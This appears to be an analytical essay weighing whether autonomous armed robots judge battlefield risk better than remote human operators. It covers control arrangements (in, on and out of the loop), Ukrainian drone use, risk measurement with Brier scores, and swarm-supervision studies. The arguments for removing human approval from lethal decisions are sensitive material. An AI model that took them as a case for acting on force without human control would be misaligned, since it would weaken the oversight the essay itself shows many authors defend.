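# Could autonomous military robots judge battlefield risk better than the humans who operate them remotely?

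## The argument and the ways military robots are controlled

Military robots are machines that armed forces use in place of people to scout, carry loads, clear explosives or fight. They include aircraft, boats, tracked ground vehicles and fixed sentry guns. For most armed robots, a human operator watches a video feed and decides when to fire. Since the early 2000s, some engineers, philosophers and military officers have argued that this operator is a weakness. In their view, a machine that assessed danger for itself would fight better and might make fewer mistakes that kill civilians.

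In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot by this definition, because a person controls it entirely. The Predator drone is a robot because it handles some of its own navigation, even though a crew flies it from the ground. They define autonomy as a machine's capacity, once activated, to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, "at least in some areas of operation". That qualification matters because a weapon can steer itself and still depend on a person for everything else.

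### Teleoperation and the three control arrangements

A teleoperator controls a robot from a distance through a data link and a screen. The robot's sensors send images over the link to a control unit (anything from a handheld device to a console in an armored vehicle), and the teleoperator sends commands back the same way. The teleoperator therefore sees only as much of the scene as the sensors pick up and the link can carry. Partly for this reason, the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the summary of a workshop held with US Army support, describes the human controller as "a crucial bottleneck". This limit affects ground robots more than aircraft, since driving over broken terrain takes more detailed imagery than the links of the time could deliver. The summary also advises, at its opening, that humans have to stay in the control loop against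 an intelligent enemy, whose moves are hard to predict. This is compatible with calling the controller a bottleneck, because the person can be the slowest part of the system and still cope best with surprise.

Teleoperation is the tightest form of control. Writers on the subject usually classify the full range of control methods by what the machine does at the point of using force. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the plainest version of this classification (CNAS, 2015).

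With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve an action before taking it. Drones such as the Predator and Reaper are in this category. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a person pilots these aircraft remotely and controls any use of their weapons at all times.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. Normally an operator selects the targets and fires. When more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches the gun to automatic. The computer then selects targets and fires, and the operator can halt it with an override switch.

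With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is running. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which users program before launch to fly to a given area and search for one class of target by its electromagnetic emissions. More than ten countries operate it, according to defense researcher T. X. Hammes in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023).

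These labels describe the relation between person and machine. CNAS treats the machine's intelligence as a separate dimension, and the old-fashioned landmine shows why. Someone chooses where to bury it and how much weight sets it off, and after that no human has any part in what it does. It counts as out of the loop even though it has no judgment. Removing the person doesn't make a weapon better at assessing risk, so anyone who wants to replace the teleoperator's judgment has to show that the machine has some of its own.

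A single weapon can also have different degrees of autonomy for different functions. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds its targets by itself but does not fire by itself. Many guided munitions steer and detonate by themselves, but a person aims them. The experimental ground vehicles that an Army speaker described at the 2004 workshop had covered more than 90 percent of their test distance without a driver's input, but that result has no bearing on whether such a vehicle could tell a fighter from a civilian.

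Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee that the human exercises judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a US delegation at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little if any judgment. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon that runs without any human oversight can still be under control, provided people have set tight limits beforehand on where it operates and what it may attack.

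### Control in practice in 2026

In 2026 most armed robots are still teleoperated or need a person's approval before they fire. Ukraine is the main testing ground, and Al Jazeera, among others, reported in May that people were still in control there. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes remotely operated armed ground robots that held frontline positions for 45 days in a row in late 2025. Many Ukrainian frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making drones fully autonomous. Some weapons have apparently already killed without human control. A senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two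 years earlier, and the New York Times reported in August that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians. The first account relies on the word of an industry insider. The reasons for the trend are easier to document. Both armies jam each other's radio links, and jamming doesn't affect a drone that needs no link. Jamming and the shortage of soldiers are strong reasons to want autonomy, but they aren't evidence that a machine judges risk well.

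The United States has no rule that a human must approve each attack. Its governing policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it puts new autonomous weapons through a special approval process. The policy is less clear on how units should then use them. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, calls this a gap in the policy of the Department of War (formerly Defense) and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. AI has also entered military use through decision-support systems, which analyze data and make recommendations while people decide. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points to press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through one such system, the Maven Smart System,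 in Operation Absolute Resolve and in the Iran war. A human is formally in the loop, but part of the assessment has already moved to the machine. The advocacy group considers this spread of AI into new settings more urgent than autonomy itself.

### The argument in six premises

A risk assessment here is an estimate of how likely each possible harm is and how bad it would be. A risk feature is an observable property of a situation that is evidence of danger. A decision rule uses the risk assessment to determine whether the robot acts, holds back or asks a human.

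| | Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human control of each action costs a robot speed and effectiveness. | Measuring what remote control costs in speed and effectiveness |
| 2 | Teleoperators misjudge risk. | Measuring how well remote operators judge risk |
| 3 | Designers can specify the features that make a situation risky. | Choosing the features from which a machine would infer risk |
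| 4 | Programmers can write a decision rule over those features. | Setting the rule for acting, holding back or asking a human |
| 5 | So a robot could judge risk better than a teleoperator. | Testing whether the machine is the better judge |
| 6 | So armed forces should allow it to act on its own judgment. | Deciding whether a better judge of risk may be given the decision |

The two inferences marked by "so" are weaker than they appear. Even if a teleoperator misjudges risk, a rule written by a programmer may do worse, so only a direct comparison can establish premise 5. Premise 6 needs an additional moral claim, because someone could accept that the machine estimates danger more accurately and still insist that a person answer for the killing. Speed is also a separate consideration, because if human control is slow enough to lose battles, commanders have a motive to remove it even where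 the machine judges no better.

No single author seems to have stated the whole argument. It is a reconstruction from several, who were often after something slightly different.

Premise 1 goes back to Thomas Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. Adams expected coming weapons to be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for them to follow. Later enthusiasts have relied heavily on the article. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) calls it prescient, while noting that many in the military make the case with some reluctance. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reports a US Army exercise with results consistent with his prediction. But Adams's prediction concerns human capacity, and implies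 that a person's decision would come too late, not that it would be wrong.

Lin and colleagues are the standard source for the claim that humans judge badly. They write that robots do not get tired, lose sleep or become demoralized, and that they lack the fear, adrenaline and anger that lead soldiers to overreact or take revenge. They argue that a robot need not be ethically perfect, only better than humans at staying within the laws of war, which they consider a low standard given how often soldiers break those laws. A shorter version, *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), supports the point with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved respect and dignity, and about 10 percent reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily.

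The same paper contains evidence against premise 4. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned and killed nine friendly soldiers. Large programs have millions of lines of code that no one person has read in full, so nobody can predict with certainty how the parts will interact. A robot that learns from experience is even harder to predict. Lin and colleagues see these as reasons to design the robots carefully, but they still support the research.

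The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends premises 3 and 4 most boldly. He holds that much of moral and legal life consists in disciplining ourselves to follow rules, and that rules are exactly what a programmer can put into a machine. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) offers a more modest example, an imagined mission in which a ground robot carrying a wounded soldier meets more dust on the trail than planners expected and calculates that it might get stuck. The risk passes a preset threshold, and the commander learns of it and approves a detour. The example contains all the elements of the argument: features, an estimate, a threshold and a human to consult. However, the robot is deciding about a route, not an attack.

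The nearest thing to the complete argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, an essay of 2013. He gives six reasons why robots might eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do:

- A robot need not protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can hold fire.
- It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
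- Its designers can leave out anger and fear.
- It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit of people under stress of fitting new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine more information from more sources before firing than a person could in the time.
- It can watch the soldiers around it and report abuses.

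Arkin writes about compliance with the laws of war, and risk assessment is only part of that. His prototype, an "ethical governor" that checks a robot's use of force, had run only in simulation. His position is also more cautious than premise 6. He expects success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations, and supports a moratorium in the meantime. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, adds that states should ban the technology if it cannot reduce harm to civilians.

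Hammes, in his essay for the Atlantic Council, reaches premise 6 in fewer steps. He argues that thousands of drones will soon be in the air at once, that no force can find a pilot for each, and that a country wrongs its people if it sends them to war without the weapons to win. He makes an exception, which his allies tend to overlook, for conditions like those of the long American campaign of drone strikes on individuals. Crews prepared each of those missions over days or weeks, and officers usually consulted lawyers. Hammes thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons under those conditions and still would be. His case therefore depends on the pace of fighting and the number of drones, and hardly at all on how well the machine judges. Hill and Gerras (2026), writing for the US Army War College, do consider the quality of the machine's judgment, but for decisions made by national leaders.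 They ask whether an AI programmed to minimize human risk could decide more compassionately than a leader whom AI merely assists.

Most of these writers, including Arkin and Lin's group, compare the robot with a soldier on the spot, who is frightened, tired and within range of enemy fire. A teleoperator is in much less danger. A teleoperated robot can already hold fire without risking its operator's life, carry whatever sensors an autonomous one would, and record what nearby troops are doing. Three of Arkin's six reasons are therefore reasons to send a robot, whoever controls it. The other three are freedom from emotion, freedom from scenario fulfillment and faster handling of information. These could favor an autonomous robot over a teleoperated one, but only to the extent that teleoperators are angry, prone to see what they expect, or too slow.

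## Deciding which risks are compared and what counts as better

Premises 1 to 5 appear in a short passage of the Navy study by Lin and colleagues. They write that military robots "may soon have better capabilities to judge real-time risks" than a teleoperator thousands of miles away, and that with enough research and testing, engineers could program in the objective features of those risks and an algorithm for assessing them. To check this prediction, we first need to specify more clearly which risks it covers and what would make one judge better than another.

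### The risk a robot assesses and the risk it poses

The risk a robot assesses is danger in its surroundings, such as the chance that an approaching car carries a bomb, which is different from the risk that the robot itself does harm through a malfunction, a hacked link or an attack on the wrong person. In this passage, Lin and colleagues shift from the risk a robot poses to the risk it assesses. While discussing whether robots are safe enough to deploy, they argue that people are badly equipped to estimate the danger from autonomous robots, which films such as *The Terminator* have exaggerated. A few lines later they conclude that robots may outdo teleoperators at judging risk in real time. But public fear of killer robots is not evidence of how well a trained operator judges the danger from an approaching car.

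A single machine can also do well on one of the two risks and badly on the other. A sentry gun might estimate the intentions of everyone in front of it very accurately and still kill its own crew because of a software fault. Because a robot can do harm without misjudging a situation, a regulator deciding whether a weapon is safe to field needs more than a record of its judgment.

### Whose risk, and by what measure

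Lin and colleagues ask which serious risks are acceptable and to whom: soldiers, non-combatants, the environment or the robots themselves. Risk to the mission should be included too, since a patrol that avoids every doubtful situation may fail at its task. An assessor can judge one of these risks well and another badly. For example, a robot guarding a convoy might locate gunfire faster than any teleoperator and so give the troops better warning. If it could not tell whether men on a roof were preparing an ambush or repairing the roof, its estimates of the danger to civilians would be worse. A test that used only ambushes would still rank the robot above the teleoperator.

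*Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette 1991), a philosopher's study of how governments assess hazards, describes a peacetime case in which reducing one group's risk raised another's. US regulators required guard rails around meat-cutting machines. The rails made accidents less likely for workers, but they were unsanitary and made consumers more likely to eat infected meat. Writers on war call a similar shift of risk from soldiers to civilians "risk transfer". Lin and colleagues point out that in war each side is also trying to increase the probability of harm to its enemy. A robot therefore can't simply minimize all harm, so someone has to tell it which harms to reduce.

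Many analysts express a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with an influential study of reactor safety in 1975. If deaths are the measure of severity, a 10 percent chance of killing one person and a 1 percent chance of killing ten both come to 0.1 expected deaths. A commander might reasonably treat those two situations differently, so reporting probability and severity separately is better. An assessor can also be right about one and wrong about the other, for example by correctly recognizing an armed man but failing to notice that he is standing next to a school.

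Which option counts as safer also depends on the unit of measurement. In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1997) notes that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much safer by deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous by deaths per employee. The same could happen with armed robots. Suppose teleoperated robots carry out 100 attacks a month and kill two civilians, while autonomous ones carry out 400 and kill four. The autonomous robots kill half as many civilians per attack but twice as many in total. The rate per attack is the right figure for judging the quality of each decision, but people who live nearby have more reason to care about the total.

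### How far an estimate of risk can be objective

Lin and colleagues contrast the "subjective risk" that people see in robots with the "actual objective risk" of deploying them. In its technical sense, objective risk is how often a harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why opinion isn't enough with the example of someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. That person is uncertain but in no danger of poisoning, because grass snakes aren't poisonous.

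Slovic accepts that dangers are real but denies that risk is objective. He argues that an engineer's estimate depends on judgment at every stage, from the choice of harms to the choice of model. Even counting deaths involves values, because it treats a child's death and an old person's as equal, whereas counting lost years of life gives the child's more weight. The way risks are presented also affects decisions. In an experiment he cites on lung cancer treatment, the share of people choosing radiation over surgery rose from 18 to 44 percent when researchers restated the chances of survival as chances of dying. Physicians shifted as much as laypeople did. Slovic concludes that whoever defines risk controls the solution. For an armed robot, that would be the people who choose its list of harms and how much weight each gets, perhaps years before it encounters a civilian.

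Shrader-Frechette argues against contrasting the "actual" risk that experts calculate with the "perceived" risk that everyone else feels. Reliable frequencies exist only for events with a long record, so experts also have to estimate the risks of a new technology. In 1962 geologists studied a proposed site for radioactive waste at Maxey Flats, Kentucky, and scientists calculated that buried plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Ten years after the site opened, plutonium turned up two miles away.

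That case also counts against the view that risk estimates are only points of view, because the plutonium had moved and the prediction was wrong. Shrader-Frechette herself thinks that every estimate involves value judgments, but that people can still test estimates against what happens and reject the ones that fail. Supporters of machine assessment therefore have a good reply to Slovic, which is that once people agree on which harm to estimate, they can compare a robot's probabilities and a teleoperator's with the outcomes. This is harder to do in war, where the outcome is often unknown. For example, if a robot destroys a vehicle, nobody may ever learn what the driver intended.

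A frequency also depends on which past cases are counted. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described this "problem of the reference class" in 1949: a single event belongs to many classes, and each may give it a different probability. A pickup approaching a checkpoint at dusk may belong to the pickups on that road, the vehicles that have ignored a signal to stop, and the vehicles on the move in the week after a bombing. Attackers might have driven 1 in 1,000 of the pickups and 1 in 50 of the vehicles that ignored the signal. Both figures would be correct, but that wouldn't determine which one the robot should use. Narrowing the class to vehicles exactly like this one would leave no past cases to count. The 2026 paper argues that this is not really a problem, because a probability is always a prediction from some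 description of the case, but the robot's designers still have to choose the description.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that the choice is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose a machine and a teleoperator often give very different probabilities that the same vehicles are hostile. Researchers collect a large group of vehicles that the machine rates as much more likely to be hostile than the teleoperator does, and count how many were hostile. The two cannot both be right about that group. Correcting whichever is wrong reduces its error, and the researchers then look for another group on which the two disagree. The process ends after a limited number of rounds, when the two give nearly the same probabilities for nearly every vehicle.

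Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees agreement, not truth. It also works only if both parties accept the same data and the data resemble later cases. An enemy who changes tactics can break the second condition. For the few cases that remain in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest more human deliberation or giving the person concerned the benefit of the doubt.

Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine what a risk is and the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. That seems right for robots. People have to decide which harms count, how much each one weighs and which cases are relevantly alike. Once they have decided, one assessor can be objectively more accurate than another.

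### Which risks are acceptable

An accurate estimate of a risk doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Lin and colleagues list several factors that affect whether the risk from robots is acceptable, including consent. Second-hand smoke is more objectionable than smoking, even where the danger is smaller, because the passive smoker never agreed to it. Civilians in a war zone have not agreed to the presence of armed robots either. A related factor is informed consent, which requires people to know what they are agreeing to.

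Lin and colleagues conclude that the morality of deploying robots doesn't depend on informed consent. The laws of war give enemy soldiers no right to know what weapons they face and give civilians no right to know their exact level of risk. Soldiers have no general right to be safe from their own army's weapons. Shrader-Frechette, writing about industrial hazards, sets a much stricter standard, under which imposing a risk is justifiable only if the people affected have freely consented and been compensated. Hardly any act of war would meet that standard, so anyone who applies it to robots in particular has to explain why it shouldn't also rule out artillery.

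Who is affected matters more to Lin and colleagues' case. They hold that robots must be at least as good as human soldiers at avoiding civilian harm, because civilians, unlike soldiers, have not knowingly taken on a dangerous role. They consider the seriousness of the harm separately from its probability. The harm should be no more serious than the military objective requires, and before a robot goes near civilians, testers need to know how likely harm is and how certain they can be of that estimate.

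The remaining factor is who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Lin and colleagues reject leaving this to each soldier's good-faith judgment, mainly because civilians bear the risk without choosing it. They also consider the judgment of a reasonable person, meaning a fair and informed member of the relevant community. They settle on what they call an objective standard, under which evidence or expert testimony must establish that a risk is unacceptable. This standard has a "first-generation problem", because the evidence may not exist until somebody has been harmed. They propose testing the robots at length and in stages in places without people, then deploying them once their mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

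Such tests could produce objective evidence, but setting the pass mark would still be a value judgment. An average can hide higher risks to particular groups. Shrader-Frechette observes that a city can have an acceptable average level of air pollution while its Black residents live in the dirtiest neighborhoods. Similarly, a robot could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but misjudge farmers carrying tools more often.

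### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration and discrimination both matter when researchers compare probabilities with outcomes. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an assessor gives each vehicle in a group a 20 percent chance of being hostile, about one in five should turn out to be hostile. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to real threats than to harmless cases. This statistical property is separate from the legal duty of distinction.

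The Brier score combines the two in one number. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, defines it as the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability given to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. An assessor gets the lowest average score by stating the true probabilities, so exaggerating them doesn't help.

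Suppose 100 vehicles approach a checkpoint and 5 are hostile. Assessor A gives every vehicle a 5 percent chance of being hostile. Assessor B picks out 10 vehicles as dangerous.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 5% for all 100 | 60% for 10 vehicles, 1% for the other 90 |
| Hostile vehicles | 5 of 100 | 4 of the 10, 1 of the 90 |
| Calibration | Exact | Much too high for the 10, about right for the 90 |
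| Discrimination | None | Good |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0379 |

For A, the 5 hostile vehicles each contribute 0.95² and the 95 harmless ones each contribute 0.05². The total is 4.75, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0475. For B, the ten suspects contribute 4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6² = 2.80, and the other ninety contribute 0.99² + 89 × 0.01² = 0.989. Dividing the sum by 100 gives about 0.038.

A is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out attackers. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) makes the same point about any model that predicts the base rate for every case, and recommends splitting the score into three parts, a method long standard in weather forecasting. Both assessors' scores start at 0.0475, which reflects how common hostile vehicles are. B's poor calibration adds 0.0040 and its discrimination subtracts 0.0136, giving B a score of 0.0379.

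So B has the better score, but whether it is good enough depends on what people do with its estimates. Anyone who attacked every vehicle that B rates above 50 percent would attack all ten suspects, six of which are harmless. The same estimates would be very useful for deciding which vehicles to inspect, because ten inspections would find four of the five attackers.

The Brier score also contains a value judgment. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score amounts to an average over every possible view of how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, weighting each view equally. Medical critics had objected that this includes trade-offs no doctor would accept, so the paper offers a version that averages only over a plausible range of trade-offs.

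For the 100 vehicles, whether A or B does better depends on the range of views considered about how bad a needless attack is compared with a missed attacker. The user here attacks whenever the assessor's estimate makes attacking the less bad choice. If a needless attack is as bad as a miss, the user makes seven errors with B (six needless attacks and one miss) and five with A (all misses, because the user never attacks). If a needless attack is more than one and a half times as bad, the user holds fire every time with either assessor, so they tie. B does better only on views that treat a needless attack as clearly less bad than a miss.

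Scores from different places cannot safely be compared. Hoessly shows that forecasting the base rate for every case always scores the base rate minus its square. On a quiet road where only 1 percent of vehicles are hostile, an assessor that did this would score 0.0099 and appear to beat B easily, even though it could not tell hostile vehicles from harmless ones. Small samples can also mislead. In one of Hoessly's simulations of a medical prediction task, with 300 cases per run, perfect forecasts usually scored between 0.037 and 0.074, and forecasts that were ten percentage points too high usually scored between 0.050 and 0.080. A fair test would therefore give the robot and the teleoperator the same large set of cases.

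### When an assessor knows what it is acting on

An assessor can also be right by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks when a soldier, a machine or a team of both knows that a person is a civilian. The traditional answer is that they know it if they believe it, have good reason to believe it, and are right. Suppose a soldier believes someone is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The belief may be true, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier doesn't know that the person is a civilian.

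A justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when a normally reliable data feed warns of civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there anyway. The soldier's belief is true and well supported, so a Brier score would count it as a success, but the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. According to the philosopher Robert Nozick, a belief is knowledge only if it would change if the facts did. A teleoperator who watches a faked video feed fails this test just as a machine does.

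Many learning systems reach conclusions that even their makers can't explain. Devitt's answer is reliabilism, the view that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can give the reasons. Devitt refines this with Ernest Sosa's comparison of a believer to an archer. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it hits the target because of the archer's skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's skill, and Sosa calls this animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding how the belief came about and how it fits with everything else one knows.

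Devitt applies these ideas to three kinds of system. The first acts only on knowledge, so it has to work within narrow limits. Devitt's example is the Phalanx gun, which can work this way because only weapons are likely to match its criteria for speed and course. The second acts on degrees of belief, as a supply vehicle does when it plans a route among obstacles whose movements it can't fully predict. The third is a drone that uses degrees of belief for navigation and other low-risk tasks, but needs reflective knowledge before it uses lethal force. At that point Devitt also requires "appropriate human input and control", so people remain involved in the attack even though the machine does much of the assessment.

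Devitt also describes a drone that normally confirms a target using its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the drone loses communications, it has only the image recognition left, and Devitt says it may have to withdraw. This weakens the case for autonomy as an answer to jamming, because jamming may cut off both the teleoperator and the evidence that justified the attack.

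Devitt expects people to demand far more of a machine than of a soldier in the same conditions, but does not say how competent a system must be before an authority releases it into combat. A higher standard for machines makes sense because one soldier's bad judgment affects one unit, whereas a fault in a robot's software could recur in thousands of copies.

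## Measuring what remote control costs in speed and effectiveness

Premise 1, about performance, has the most evidence behind it. Teleoperated robots lose time, and many never reach their targets. But some of these losses come from the radio link and some from the difficulty of steering, and engineers can reduce both while a person still decides whether to attack. Only the time the person takes to decide is a reason to remove them.

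### Where a teleoperated robot loses time and capacity

Most of the recent evidence comes from first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive quadcopters that a pilot in video goggles steers into a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, reports signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time a truck going 40 kilometers per hour moves 22 to 33 meters, so the pilot is steering toward a place the truck has already left. Chasing the truck from behind gives the pilot more time to react, because the gap closes slowly. If the truck is coming toward the drone or crossing its path, the pilot has to guess where it will be.

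The link may also fail altogether. A jammer drowns out the control signal with noise on the same frequency. Russian units use portable jammers that protect about 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment, so a drone loses contact during its final approach. Hills and buildings block the signal too. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that a pilot who expects to lose the signal near the ground can climb, point the drone at the target and let inertia carry it there. This is much less precise when the target is as small as a doorway.

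Jajcay's drones had no compass or satellite navigation, and the pilot's camera showed only what was in front. A second person, the navigator, followed the target on video from other drones and told the pilot where to fly. Ground robots can also need two people. According to Breaking Defense, a trade news site, the Robotic Combat Vehicles that the US Army was testing in 2020 each had a remote driver and a remote gunner, so remote control had not reduced the size of the crew.

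An operator close to the fighting also stops watching the surroundings. *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2010) describes a field test of this for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a five-person squad with Airsoft guns attacked a fixed position alongside a ground robot. Steering the robot by joystick took one squad member 70 percent of the mission, and that operator typically stood in the open and did not fight. When the robot chose among six preset behaviors, such as following the machine gunner or bringing ammunition, monitoring it took 10 percent of the operator's time. The operator could then take cover and shoot, and the robot needed about one seventy-third of the network traffic. The test had one squad and one operator, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

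The robot in that test calculated where the enemy was from the direction the soldiers were aiming their weapons. It didn't assess danger for itself, as Dorneich and colleagues deliberately left the interpretation of the scene to the soldiers. Automating the robot's response to a threat freed up the operator's attention.

The number of robots that one person can handle depends on how much of the work is automated. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders in DARPA field exercises at mock towns on military training sites. In the last exercise, one person supervised more than 100 ground and air vehicles, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time. They chose a "play", a ready-made group maneuver, and made small adjustments to it instead of steering the vehicles themselves.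 Adams told Oregon State University that one person could not drive that many vehicles individually.

Counting one person per hundred robots also understates how many people a swarm needs. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the same DARPA program, lists five human roles its swarm required, including support staff in the field and an engineer who monitored the robots' health. The swarm commander set the objectives, and a separate operator turned them into instructions for the swarm.

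Large, sudden changes in the size of a swarm can make it harder to supervise. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to say what color it was. Adding or removing two to four drones between clips made no clear difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more. In a battle, a supervisor could face such a jump when reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set a universal limit on robots per person, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the behavior of the swarm.

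### The Army's swarm simulation

The best-known evidence for premise 1 comes from simulated battles that DARPA and the US Army ran under the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) program. Breaking Defense reported on them in 2020 from a conference where the speakers were anonymous. The simulation combined 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. Once a swarm had a mission, it could organize itself, recognize threats and deal with them. The program's representative said that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

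According to the report, these interruptions caused several problems. They slowed the robot down, because it had to send an image and wait for a person to look at it and press a button, which the speaker called "an eternity at machine speed". The robot also needs a working connection to get permission, and it can't act without one. That connection has to carry far more data than a yes or no, because the human needs at least one clear picture, and often video. Finally, a person who directs every step limits the robots to tactics that a person would think of. In simulated fights, learning systems try enormous numbers of odd moves, most of which fail, but a few work surprisingly well.

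It is less clear whether the interrupted units lost. Smithsonian Magazine reports that human interference slowed units enough to make them lose to companies with less human involvement, but the Breaking Defense report it cites doesn't describe any defeats. It contains only the speaker's prediction that "we're going to lose" if AI has to work at human speed.

Neither article reports the number of battles, the number of soldiers who took part, how often the swarms misidentified a target, or whether there were any simulated civilians to harm. Breaking Defense describes the simulated environment as "radically simplified" and adds that AI could not yet do the same things in the real world. The misidentification rate matters a great deal for the result because checking a target takes time but prevents some mistakes. If the simulated swarms hardly ever misidentified a target, the simulation would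 have counted the time spent on checks but almost none of their benefit.

Some of the interruptions may also have come from inexperience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and step in when they thought it was in trouble. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people who knew robotics or the simulator, giving the robot less time to solve the problem by itself. Only five participants were experienced, and they all risked only lost time if the robot got stuck. Soldiers have more reason to step in early when a robot is about to shoot. Still, the study suggests that training could reduce the delay without removing the human's authority to intervene.

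Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew a different lesson from SESU. He told New Scientist that partial human oversight will "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

### Robots that help a person decide

SESU compared more supervision with less, but it did not measure whether the people decided well. Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, did measure this, in a virtual-reality game. Twenty-five experienced video game players walked through a simulated city, collecting treasure and avoiding adversaries who chased them. Three drones searched the city and marked possible adversaries on a small map in the player's view. Each participant played ten five-minute rounds, with no robots or with one of four kinds of control:

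- **Waypoint control:** the player drew a path for each drone.
- **User coverage control:** the player shaded the areas of interest on a tablet, and the drones divided the search among themselves.
- **Shared coverage control:** the drones combined the player's shading with areas that they had picked out themselves, giving each equal weight.
- **Fully autonomous coverage control:** the drones chose where to search, and the player gave no instructions.

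Redirecting all three drones by waypoint took 12 actions, so players often redirected only one. Shading took three actions regardless of the number of drones.

At every intersection a computer program, the "optimal agent", estimated how many points each possible turn was likely to earn, looking six intersections ahead. Schlafly and colleagues compared the player's choice with the program's by means of regret:

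Regret = expected score of the best turn − expected score of the turn the player took

If the best turn was worth two points on average and the player's turn half a point, the regret was 1.5. The program used only the information available to the player, so a player whose drones had missed an adversary was not penalized for failing to avoid it. This would help any study of remote operators distinguish poor judgment from poor information.

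As the drones became more autonomous, players' decisions had lower regret and their heartbeats slowed, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of more spare attention. But fully autonomous drones left the final score practically the same as having no drones, because the drones couldn't detect where the player wanted to go. Only shared control raised the score, and it was the only arrangement that reduced the player's workload and improved decisions while taking the player's intentions into account.

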